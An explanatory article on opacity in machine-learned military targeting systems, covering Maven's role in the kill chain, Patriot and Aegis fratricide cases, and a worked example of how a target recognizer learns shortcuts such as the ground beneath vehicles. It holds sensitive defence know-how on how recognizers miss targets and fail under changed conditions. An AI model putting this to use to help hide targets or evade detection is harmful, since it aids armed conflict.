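# Opacity in Machine-Learned Military Targeting and Decision Systems

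## What a targeting system does and what makes it opaque

The opacity of a computer system is the degree to which a person cannot find out how it turns inputs into outputs. Opacity has become a military concern because armed forces now use machine-learned software to recognize and rank targets and to advise commanders. Such software tells a missile launcher from a fuel truck using numbers that a training process adjusted until the software's answers fit a set of examples, not rules that a person wrote down. An officer who sees a vehicle marked on a screen may be unable to find out why the software marked it.

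The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US Defense Department. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, use it to analyze intelligence and operations data. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, it helped US forces strike thousands of targets in rapid succession. The department also uses it for supply, readiness and budget data.

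### From sensor to strike

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps, together called the "kill chain". Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software can now take part in every step, as the example of a single mobile missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood shows.

A computer-vision model is a program that has learned from examples to find objects in images, such as satellite pictures. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, such algorithms can find launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, among other objects, for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The detections then appear as a layer in Maven that the whole staff can see at once. These models usually give each detection a confidence score, and the software reports only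 those above a set threshold, so some candidates are removed before anyone looks. If a launcher in a wood scores just below the threshold, the staff see what looks like an empty wood, with no sign that the model found a candidate there.

A single detection shows only that a shape was at one place at one time. To fix and track the launcher, the staff need other evidence, such as drone video or an intercepted radio signal, and Maven's main job is to combine these sources. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven had 179 data sources in 2024 for Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, and that the number has grown significantly since. AI models look for patterns in these data, and in live video a possible target appears inside a yellow box. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's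 chief AI officer explaining in a demonstration that operators can switch kinds of data on and off. Doing so can show an operator which feeds contain a trace of the launcher, but not how heavily a model relied on each one.

Nominating a target means proposing that commanders consider attacking it. In the same demonstration, this took three mouse clicks ("left click, right click, left click"). A person makes the clicks, but chooses among objects that the models have already picked out.

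The next step is ranking, since a staff may well have more nominated targets than aircraft and missiles to send. It involves choosing which weapon to use and which target to hit first. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby weapons by measures such as time to strike. To order the targets, the software may apply a formula that people wrote or a score from a trained model. An operator who sees only the finished list cannot tell which it used.

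Then a person with the authority to order a strike approves or refuses. Approval can take very little action. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported after conversations with Palantir that its platform lets an operator approve a target while the software makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. After the attack, the staff assess the damage and may use the same sensors and models that found the launcher.

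These systems are meant to speed up targeting. The XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the subject of *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The older process was manual, from collecting the data to granting permission to fire, and the CSET researchers thought it inefficient and prone to error. The ultimate goal, according to a CSET passage in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds if one person took them in turn. Chad Wahlquist, Maven's chief architect at Palantir, has spoken of 20 people doing targeting work that once took 2,000. He was repeating statistics he had seen about a product his company sells, and the CSET figure is a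 goal, not a measurement. Still, both imply less human attention for each target.

### Systems that advise and weapons that act

Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. Such systems have uses well beyond targeting. One of the two case studies in CSET's *Beyond Targeting* is about resupplying artillery units with ammunition. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, does not need a person to approve each target. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most commonly cited definition comes from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". No definition is universally accepted, partly because autonomy comes in degrees. For example, a weapon may steer itself but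 still need a person's order to fire.

Military writers describe the human role in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A system with a human in the loop cannot proceed until a person gives positive input. A human on the loop supervises a system that proceeds unless the person steps in. With the human out of the loop, the system runs for a period without supervision. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a paper on automation and nuclear deterrence, calls this full autonomy. A decision-support system keeps a person in the loop, at least formally, while an autonomous weapon may have a person on the loop or no human supervision.

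The same trained model can be used in either kind of system, and the consequences of its opacity depend on which. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an object recognizer that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have foreseen. If the recognizer only advises, someone reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action. In an autonomous weapon, the same mistake can lead to an attack. The weapon's users could not easily have prevented this by restricting where it operates, because they did not know which mistakes to expect.

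The contrast between an advisory system and a weapon depends on a reviewer who has the footage, has time to review it, and is willing to disagree. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that a person in the loop may understand the system poorly, be too slow to intervene, or defer to the machine. At 3.6 seconds per decision, the advisory system and the weapon would be more alike than their definitions suggest.

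Autonomy and opacity are separate properties. Political scientist Michael Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview published in 2026, that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Conventional autonomous weapons typically follow fixed rules and do not adapt, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). A gun that fires by itself on rules its crew knows is highly autonomous but not very opaque. A trained recognizer may be very opaque even if it has little autonomy and only draws boxes around the objects it recognizes.

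### Where opacity comes from

A rule-based system follows conditions that people wrote. A programmer might specify that a ship's system marks as hostile any object that flies above a certain speed, heads for the ship and sends no friendly identification signal. Airline autopilots and nuclear power plants also use if-then systems. Horowitz and colleagues observe that these systems can improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones.

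A machine-learned system contains no such list for its central task. Its developers collect examples, perhaps thousands of images labeled "launcher" or "no launcher", and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the system, called weights, to bring its answers closer to the labels. In deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI, the weights are arranged in many successive layers. A working targeting system is likely to combine learned models for recognition with ordinary written software around them.

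Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about spam filters, credit scoring and other civilian systems. A company or state may deliberately keep a system's workings secret. The workings may be open to inspection, but the person inspecting them may lack the technical training to understand them. Or the learned model's form and scale may prevent even a trained person with full access from understanding it.

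All of these can affect the launcher at the edge of the wood. Suppose the software ranks targets by multiplying a value for target type by a value for how recently a sensor detected the target. The contractor treats the formula as a trade secret and the military classifies the values, so an operator who sees the launcher ranked fourth cannot find out why. The engineer who wrote the formula can work out the ranking by hand. The same system is therefore opaque to the operator but not to the engineer. Wood and Rebera, following Burrell, likewise tie opacity to users as well as to systems.

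The recognizer that found the launcher is harder to understand than the ranking formula. Disclosure or a short course would help the operator understand the formula, but neither would help the recognizer's engineer much, since the engineer already has the clearance and training and can print out every weight. No single weight stands for "launcher", and a complete record of the arithmetic from pixels to score would not give a reason that an officer could check against the photograph.

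Wood and Rebera instead distinguish between systems that are opaque in practice and systems that are opaque in principle. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow it but it has too many weights and connections to get through, or when developers replace it every few weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. It is opaque in principle when no one, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. This is hard to dispute for opacity in practice, but their claim about opacity in principle is weaker than it sounds, because their grounds for it include gaps in mathematical knowledge that research could fill.

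### Understanding a system and predicting it

Opacity matters to a soldier mainly because it can reduce a system's understandability and predictability. Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a system does what it does. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what it will do, with or without knowing why. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) treats both as requirements, meaning that an AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand.

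A system can meet either requirement and fail the other. Suppose testers run a trained recognizer on thousands of satellite images of one desert and find that it picks out nearly every launcher but almost always mistakes a certain model of water tanker for one. An operator who knows these results can predict with some confidence what the recognizer will do with the next image of that desert, including its false alarms, even if no one knows why it confuses the tanker with a launcher. The recognizer is predictable in the sense used by Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, who define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do and apply it to wrong outputs as well as right ones.

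Conversely, an operator can understand a system completely without being able to predict what it will do. One example would be a rule-based munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar that transmits on a listed frequency. The operator cannot foresee when, or whether, it will strike or which radar it will hit, because that depends on when enemy crews switch their radars on. Hand-written software can also surprise people without an enemy's involvement. Horowitz and colleagues recall that in 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international date line.

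*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, concludes that understandability and predictability are not static or universally measurable. Both depend on the operators' capacity and on the environment in which the system works. The recognizer from the desert tests becomes less predictable over a snowy forest, even though its weights are the same.

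*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, presents opacity as a barrier to the user's understanding and therefore to predicting outcomes and accounting for them. That inference is too quick for the desert, where a record of tests can stand in for understanding. Over the forest that record is a poor guide, and an operator who knew what the recognizer was responding to in the desert images would have some basis for judging whether the same cues still applied.

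### Opacity as a military problem

Horowitz brought opacity into the discussion of military power in two 2019 works. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* he and his co-authors write that the opacity of complex machines can keep operators from fully understanding them, which can lead to accidents. They give two civilian examples, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and a fatal 2016 accident involving a Tesla on autopilot. In both, the people in charge did not understand how the automation would respond to its surroundings, and they did things they probably would not have done had they known. The paper raises the same concern about nuclear early warning and command, where poorly applied automation could make systems more opaque to their users.

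By "autonomous systems", however, the three authors generally mean rule-based ones. The opacity they describe comes from how complex the automation is to its operators, and the engineers who built it might well have understood it. They treat machine learning as a newer technique that is too easy to fool to be used for high-risk tasks without human control. They thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting it, especially in nuclear operations. Outside the nuclear field, that expectation has not held up, as the spread of Maven shows. Their point about operators also applies to learned systems and is probably stronger for them, since the operator can no longer count on an engineer to be able to explain the system's behavior.

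The other work, *When Speed Kills*, is about lethal autonomous weapons and focuses on faster operations and reduced human control. In the abstract, Horowitz adds that military AI involves a great deal of uncertainty, both because of the range of what may prove possible and because of "the opacity of their programming". He does not specify there who cannot see into the programming, which is relevant in an article about deterrence because a rival's ignorance can matter as much as an operator's.

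Later writers have not settled what opacity is. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* locates it in a model's hard-to-interpret decision processes. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a system as opaque to the person its output affects, and its examples of outputs include a refused credit card and "target identified and engaged". *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of military AI, finds the meaning of transparency just as unsettled, and includes explainability, predictability and reliability among its dimensions. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the announcement of Holland Michel's study, describes "significant ambiguity" over what it means for a system to be predictable or understandable.

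"Military opacity" has no agreed meaning. The working definition here is opacity in military operations, whether it affects the operator, the investigator or the adversary. The operator has to decide before the strike, perhaps in seconds, from the information on the screen. An investigator has more time after the strike, but needs access to classified records and to the version of the model that was running that day, which its developers may since have replaced. The adversary has no access to the system and can judge it only by what it does. A government has good reason to reduce opacity for its own operators and preserve it against an enemy, but these aims can conflict. A clear account of how a recognizer finds launchers would also help the enemy hide them.

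## What operators could know about earlier automated weapons

Armed forces had weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves long before they had trained recognizers. Michael Horowitz's figure of about 40 militaries since the early 1980s mostly covers weapons that run rule-based software, which he called "good old-fashioned AI" in his ChinaTalk interview. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator turns on the algorithm and the gun picks its own targets. Horowitz also pointed to missiles that switch on a seeker after launch and destroy the radar they detect. Nobody supervises these missiles once the seeker is on, even though the radar could be on top of a school.

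People wrote the rules that earlier automated weapons followed, so the record of those weapons helps show how much of the opacity in newer systems comes from machine learning. Crews often could not tell why a target had appeared on the screen, and several times they fired on friendly or civilian aircraft.

### How a rule-based weapon decides

A defensive weapon of this kind uses radar to measure an object's position, and calculates its speed, heading and rate of climb or descent from successive positions. A separate system, identification friend or foe (IFF), sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The software compares the results with limits that people set in advance, then alerts the crew or fires. Weapons differ in which measurements they use and how much the crew decides.

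Phalanx leaves the least to its operators, because one machine searches, evaluates threats, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. The US Navy tested it at sea in 1977 and ordered the first guns in 1978, according to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. A Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, describes its targets as anti-ship missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft that have got past the ship's other defenses, and notes that an operator can override it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) explains that crews can set it to fire by itself because the ship could be lost in the time a sailor takes to approve a shot.

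Aegis, which coordinates the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, involves more people. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ship systems, computers merge data from several sensors into a single track for each object, operators select a weapon, and the software then calculates when to fire and where the missile will meet its target.

The US Army's Patriot system defends troops and bases on land against missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard. The United States deployed that system briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley argues that Safeguard's logic suited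 Patriot poorly because Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step.

A short invented rule shows how such software reaches a decision. It follows the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which explains that Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The numbers are made up, and the real criteria are certainly more complicated. The rule identifies anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself.

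1. IF the object is heading within 10 degrees of the battery
2. AND it is flying faster than 200 meters per second
3. AND it is losing height
4. AND it has sent no valid friendly reply
5. THEN label it "anti-radiation missile".
6. IF it has that label AND the mode is automatic, THEN fire unless the operator cancels.
7. IF it has that label AND the mode is semi-automatic, THEN alert the operator and wait.

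Suppose a friendly jet whose IFF equipment has failed is returning at 230 meters per second to an airfield behind the battery. While it flies level, line 3 is false and nothing happens. When it starts to descend, all the conditions are true and the software labels it a missile.

An engineer with a recording of the flight can check each condition and find the one the jet should have failed. Lines 1 and 3 describe any missile diving at the battery, so they have to stay. Line 4 worked as written, although it cannot distinguish an enemy from a friend with broken equipment. Line 2 is at fault because its limit is low enough to include an ordinary jet. If every known enemy missile flies faster than 600 meters per second, the engineer can raise the limit to 500, replay the recording and confirm that the jet no longer gets the label. The rule also shows the drawback of this change, which is that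 the battery will not recognize a missile slower than the new limit if the enemy acquires one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Before dawn on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, instantly killing its pilot and navigator. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission and had just begun its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

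The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer's classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and saw little of the surrounding air traffic.

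The crew therefore knew what label the computer had given the object and that the object had not replied. They had little way of knowing that a descending friendly jet could be given the same label. Their training covered generic threats, did not focus on spotting false alarms, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's failed transponder, the device that answers IFF signals, and found that the crew had followed procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

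After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. By Hawley's account, units kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On April 2 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Analysts later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

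Central Command gave a different account of the F/A-18 shootdown. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it found that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the center ordered the launch of two missiles. Batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Horowitz and colleagues also write that people kept the final decision in both shootdowns. If Hawley is right, the director launched the missile at the F/A-18 without meaning to, so a person made the final decision only nominally in that case.

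Hawley's version explains more, and he led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot operators, but it is one man's account, published 14 years after the event. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, heard from several of the investigations and found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Readable rules are of limited help to an investigator who lacks a good record of their inputs.

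There was less disagreement about the broader causes. Army investigators found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, throughout the Patriot community. The Army's board of inquiry criticized training built on "rote drills". Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. He had warned of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control. He also blamed the design, since automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement.

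Trusting Patriot's alerts was dangerous partly because friendly flights far outnumbered real targets. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The two wrong engagements amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count they were two of only 11 engagements, or nearly one in five. A crew that knew only how rarely the system mistook an aircraft for a missile would badly overestimate how reliable its alerts were.

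The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army has since taught trainees to query the system about why it classified a track as it did. Hawley welcomed this but reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Oko, Vincennes and Gettysburg

The Soviet satellite warning system Oko had given its operators even less information to judge by. According to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, Oko falsely reported five American missile launches just after midnight on September 26, 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and were on alert for retaliation. Oko gave the warning its highest level of confidence, with a siren and a red screen flashing "launch". The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack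 at 50/50 and reported a malfunction to his superiors. He was right, but he spoke of a funny feeling in his gut, and another officer with the same screen might have felt differently.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had an early version of Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed everyone on board. Wills, an analyst quoted by the American Homefront Project (2025), explains that the people watching the display thought an F-14 fighter was descending to attack their ship. The failure lay at least partly in how they read the display, and an engagement rule they fully understood would not have prevented that misreading.

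Aegis crews still face problems of this kind. Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, after mistaking the first for a Houthi cruise missile. One missile destroyed its target, whose two crew members ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports from the investigation that the ship's team had tagged both jets "unknown" in the mistaken belief that its IFF and its data link with other units were working, when both had been failing for weeks.

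Software was part of the problem when USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Navy officer who told reporters that a software problem affecting IFF existed "across the board" and not only on cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only human causes, such as too little joint training. The full investigation also held the ship's captain responsible, because the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him.

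### What machine learning changes

Military software was too complex for any one person to understand well before machine learning, so these cases support an obvious objection to the idea that machine learning has made weapons newly opaque. Horowitz and colleagues report that the F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need nearly two years to finish. The space shuttle had about 500,000 lines, and NASA needed teams of engineers and a very laborious process to bring the number of errors close to zero. Horowitz and colleagues consider that standard unrealistic for most software.

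The usual reply is that nobody has to understand all 20 million lines at once. Engineers can read each rule separately, trace a wrong result to the rule that produced it, and correct that rule. The Tornado inquiry supports this, since it could identify the overly broad criteria and say what should replace them. Aegis engineers also found a fault after one accident and began removing it from other ships. But that fault was already in readable code on ships in combat, and the Navy did not understand its importance until after losing a jet.

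The reply is weaker when a failure comes from a combination of parts. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, automatic mode and the standby setting both worked as designed. The disaster came from using them together while the director misunderstood or forgot what "ready" would do. No single rule was wrong, so an engineer checking the rules one at a time could have passed them all. Hawley calls such events "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system will eventually produce through unexpected interactions.

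Even so, engineers who investigate a trained recognizer's mistake will not find a line, like the speed limit in the invented rule, that explains the mistake and that they can change by itself. Horowitz's example is a munition that flies to an area and checks one image after another until its classifier finds a Russian tank. If it attacks a tractor, engineers with the recorded image and the same version of the model can usually reproduce the mistake, much as they could with Patriot. They can add pictures of tractors and retrain the model, but retraining may change its answers to other images, so they have to test it again. Or they can write a rule that blocks attacks in a certain area, but the recognizer will be just as likely to confuse tractors with tanks elsewhere.

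Leys wrote in 2018 that autonomous weapons may act in ways that are "difficult or impossible for humans to comprehend or predict". That is too broad a claim for Phalanx but much more plausible for weapons that use machine learning. One reason militaries accept this opacity is that, for many of the jobs they now give to trained recognizers, no system with human-readable rules works about as well. A handful of measurements can separate most missiles from most airliners, but nobody has managed to write comparable rules for recognizing a camouflaged tank from the pixels of a photograph.

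Machine learning may change little for an operator with a minute to decide. The Patriot crew saw a symbol and had to decide whether to believe it, much as a soldier looking at a yellow box does. The difference is larger before and after that decision. Someone who had read the Patriot's criteria could have worked out, without waiting for an accident, that a descending jet with a dead transponder would look like a missile, and an instructor could have warned crews about it. With a trained recognizer, an instructor can warn only of mistakes that testing or combat has already revealed.

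| | Rule-based weapon | Weapon with a trained recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the decision rule is | In conditions and limits that people wrote | Spread across weights that training adjusted |
| Who can read it | Engineers with access; crews, if someone teaches them | Nobody directly; engineers can study its behavior |
| How engineers trace an error | Replay the data and find the condition that let the target through | Reproduce the error, then vary the input to infer a cause |
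| How engineers fix it | Change the condition and check how it interacts with others | Retrain with new examples or add an outside rule, then retest broadly |
| How it fails in new conditions | Old limits fit cases their authors did not foresee | Unfamiliar inputs can produce wrong answers, sometimes with high confidence scores |

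## How a trained target recognizer reaches its answer

Training sets a recognizer's weights. In use, the weights stay fixed, and the software computes a score from a new image's pixels by multiplying and adding. Both stages are ordinary arithmetic, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how the result can go wrong.

### From labeled images to weights

Training begins with people going through images, drawing a box around each object of interest and naming it. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin et al., 2019) cites an estimate that labeling and other data preparation take nearly 80% of the time spent developing an AI application. The labelers' choices affect the results. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested detectors on military footage. Some correct detections scored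 badly because the labelers had included a tank's gun barrel in its box, while the detectors, which had learned from civilian images, left it out.

Imagine a recognizer that has to decide whether an image shows a missile launcher, using only two measurements. One, s, is how launcher-like the object's shape is, from 0 to 1. The other, r, is 1 if there is a desert road beneath the object and 0 if there is not. The recognizer multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds a constant:

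z = (w_s × s) + (w_r × r) + b

Here w_s is the weight for shape, w_r is the weight for the road, and b is a constant called the bias. The total, z, can be any number, so a further formula turns it into a confidence score, p, between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol e stands for a fixed number, about 2.718. If z is 0, the score is 0.5. Large positive values of z give scores close to 1, and large negative values give scores close to 0.

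Training compares the score with the label, y, which is 1 if the image shows a launcher and 0 if it does not. The size of the mistake is called the loss, L:

L = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The symbol ln means the natural logarithm. For a real launcher, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. After each image, the training procedure moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

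new w = old w − η × (p − y) × x

In this formula, w is any of the weights and x is the measurement it multiplies (for the bias, x is always 1). The learning rate, η, controls the size of the step. The product (p − y) × x is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as w rises. A weight therefore changes most when the score was badly wrong and its measurement was large.

Two images show the consequences. Suppose all the weights start at 0 and η is 1, which is far larger than usual but keeps the numbers simple. The first image shows a launcher on a desert road, so s and r are both 1. The score is 0.5 and should have been 1, so the bias and both weights rise by 0.5, which makes the road count as much as the launcher toward the next score.

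The next image shows a truck in a field, with s at 0.2 and r at 0. Its score is 0.65 and should have been 0. The shape weight falls by 0.65 × 0.2, to 0.37, because the truck looks slightly like a launcher. The road weight stays at 0.5 because the image has no road, so after two images the road counts for more than the shape.

Real training repeats this procedure many times with far more weights. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to distinguish types of ship in radar images. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and groups of 512 images, went through the data up to 100 times, and stopped early if the loss on a separate set of images no longer improved.

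### What the threshold lets through

Suppose that all the launchers in the training images stood on desert roads, all the trucks stood elsewhere, and training ended with these weights:

z = 2.0 × s + 3.0 × r − 2.5

The software reports an object if its score is at or above a threshold, here 0.6.

| Image | s | r | z | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on a desert road | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 | Reported, correctly |
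| Truck on a desert road | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | False alarm |
| Empty desert road | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | False alarm |
| Launcher on a forest track | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | Missed |
| Truck in a field | 0.2 | 0 | −2.1 | 0.11 | Ignored, correctly |

The model does well on the kinds of images it was trained on. Its loss is 0.08 for a launcher on a desert road and 0.12 for a truck in a field, so training has little left to correct. A truck on a desert road would have produced a loss of 1.24 and pushed the road weight down sharply, but the training set contained no such image.

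No threshold can report the launcher in the forest without also reporting the truck on the desert road, because the truck scores higher. A threshold low enough to report the launcher would also report every truck on a desert road and every empty stretch of road. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would remove the false alarms but would still miss the launcher.

A working detector also has to locate objects in the image. It typically scores many candidate boxes, drops those below the threshold, and keeps only the highest-scoring box where several overlap heavily. The operator sees the remaining box and perhaps its score, but neither shows how much of the score came from the road.

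### Why reading the weights does not reveal the fault

With two weights, anyone can see that the road counts for more than the shape. A real network takes in pixels, not an input called "road". Each unit in its first layer multiplies the values in a small patch of the image by weights and adds the results. In a common design, the unit passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on through dozens of layers. Anything the network has learned about roads is a pattern across many units, and those units may respond just as strongly to runways or flat roofs.

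The size of a weight does not show how important it is either. In a network of this design, an engineer could double a unit's bias and every weight leading into it, then halve every weight leading out of it, and the network would give exactly the same answers. A weight's effect also depends on the image. If a unit's output is zero for a particular image, the weights leading out of it do nothing for that image, however large they are.

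In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested networks with between 0.3 million and 28 million weights on radar images of military vehicles. Engineers can check written rules one at a time, but a weight has an effect only in combination with thousands or millions of others. An engineer who read all 28 million weights would therefore still not know whether the network relied on the road in the image.

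### Recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. Radar researchers have known for about 20 years of a case in their standard test set, MSTAR. It contains images of ten military vehicles, and the best networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of them. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained a modern network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network trained without the vehicles reached 63%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

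These figures prove that the vehicle can be identified from the ground around it, but not that a network trained on whole images identifies it that way. An earlier experiment that Shaya cites tested this more directly. Blanking out the ground cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as blanking out the vehicle did (27%). Some of that drop may have come from the blanking itself, since the network had never been given images with large empty areas.

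Shaya's test with new scenes avoids that problem. A network trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil was right 97% of the time on other images from those scenes, but only 23% of the time on images from a factory, a city and woodland. A network trained and tested on images showing only the vehicles was right 31% of the time in the new scenes. This improvement suggests that the first network relied partly on the ground.

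A shortcut does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Even with most of the background removed, the network's accuracy was 31%, compared with 95% in familiar scenes. Some ground remained in the images because the square that Shaya kept was wider than most of the vehicles, but much of the loss probably came from changes in how the vehicles themselves appeared on radar.

Shaya also tested a more specialized network, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, but it did not solve the problem. With the vehicles removed from the military set, it was still right 79% of the time, compared with 73% for a network first trained on ordinary photographs. Both scored 99% with the vehicles present, so the usual test would not have shown the difference. An operator who used either network over familiar ground would have good reason to trust it until the vehicles moved to new ground.

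### New regions, weather and angles

Shaya's change of scene is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Militaries can hardly avoid it, because they cannot choose where the next war will be. ARI, an American AI policy group, reports, citing a podcast interview, that Maven's image models had been trained mostly on images of Afghanistan. When US forces tried to track refugee movements in Ukraine with them at the start of the Russian invasion, the models were of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

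Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cited. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Its models may well have improved since then, but one would expect a trained recognizer to do worse in such conditions.

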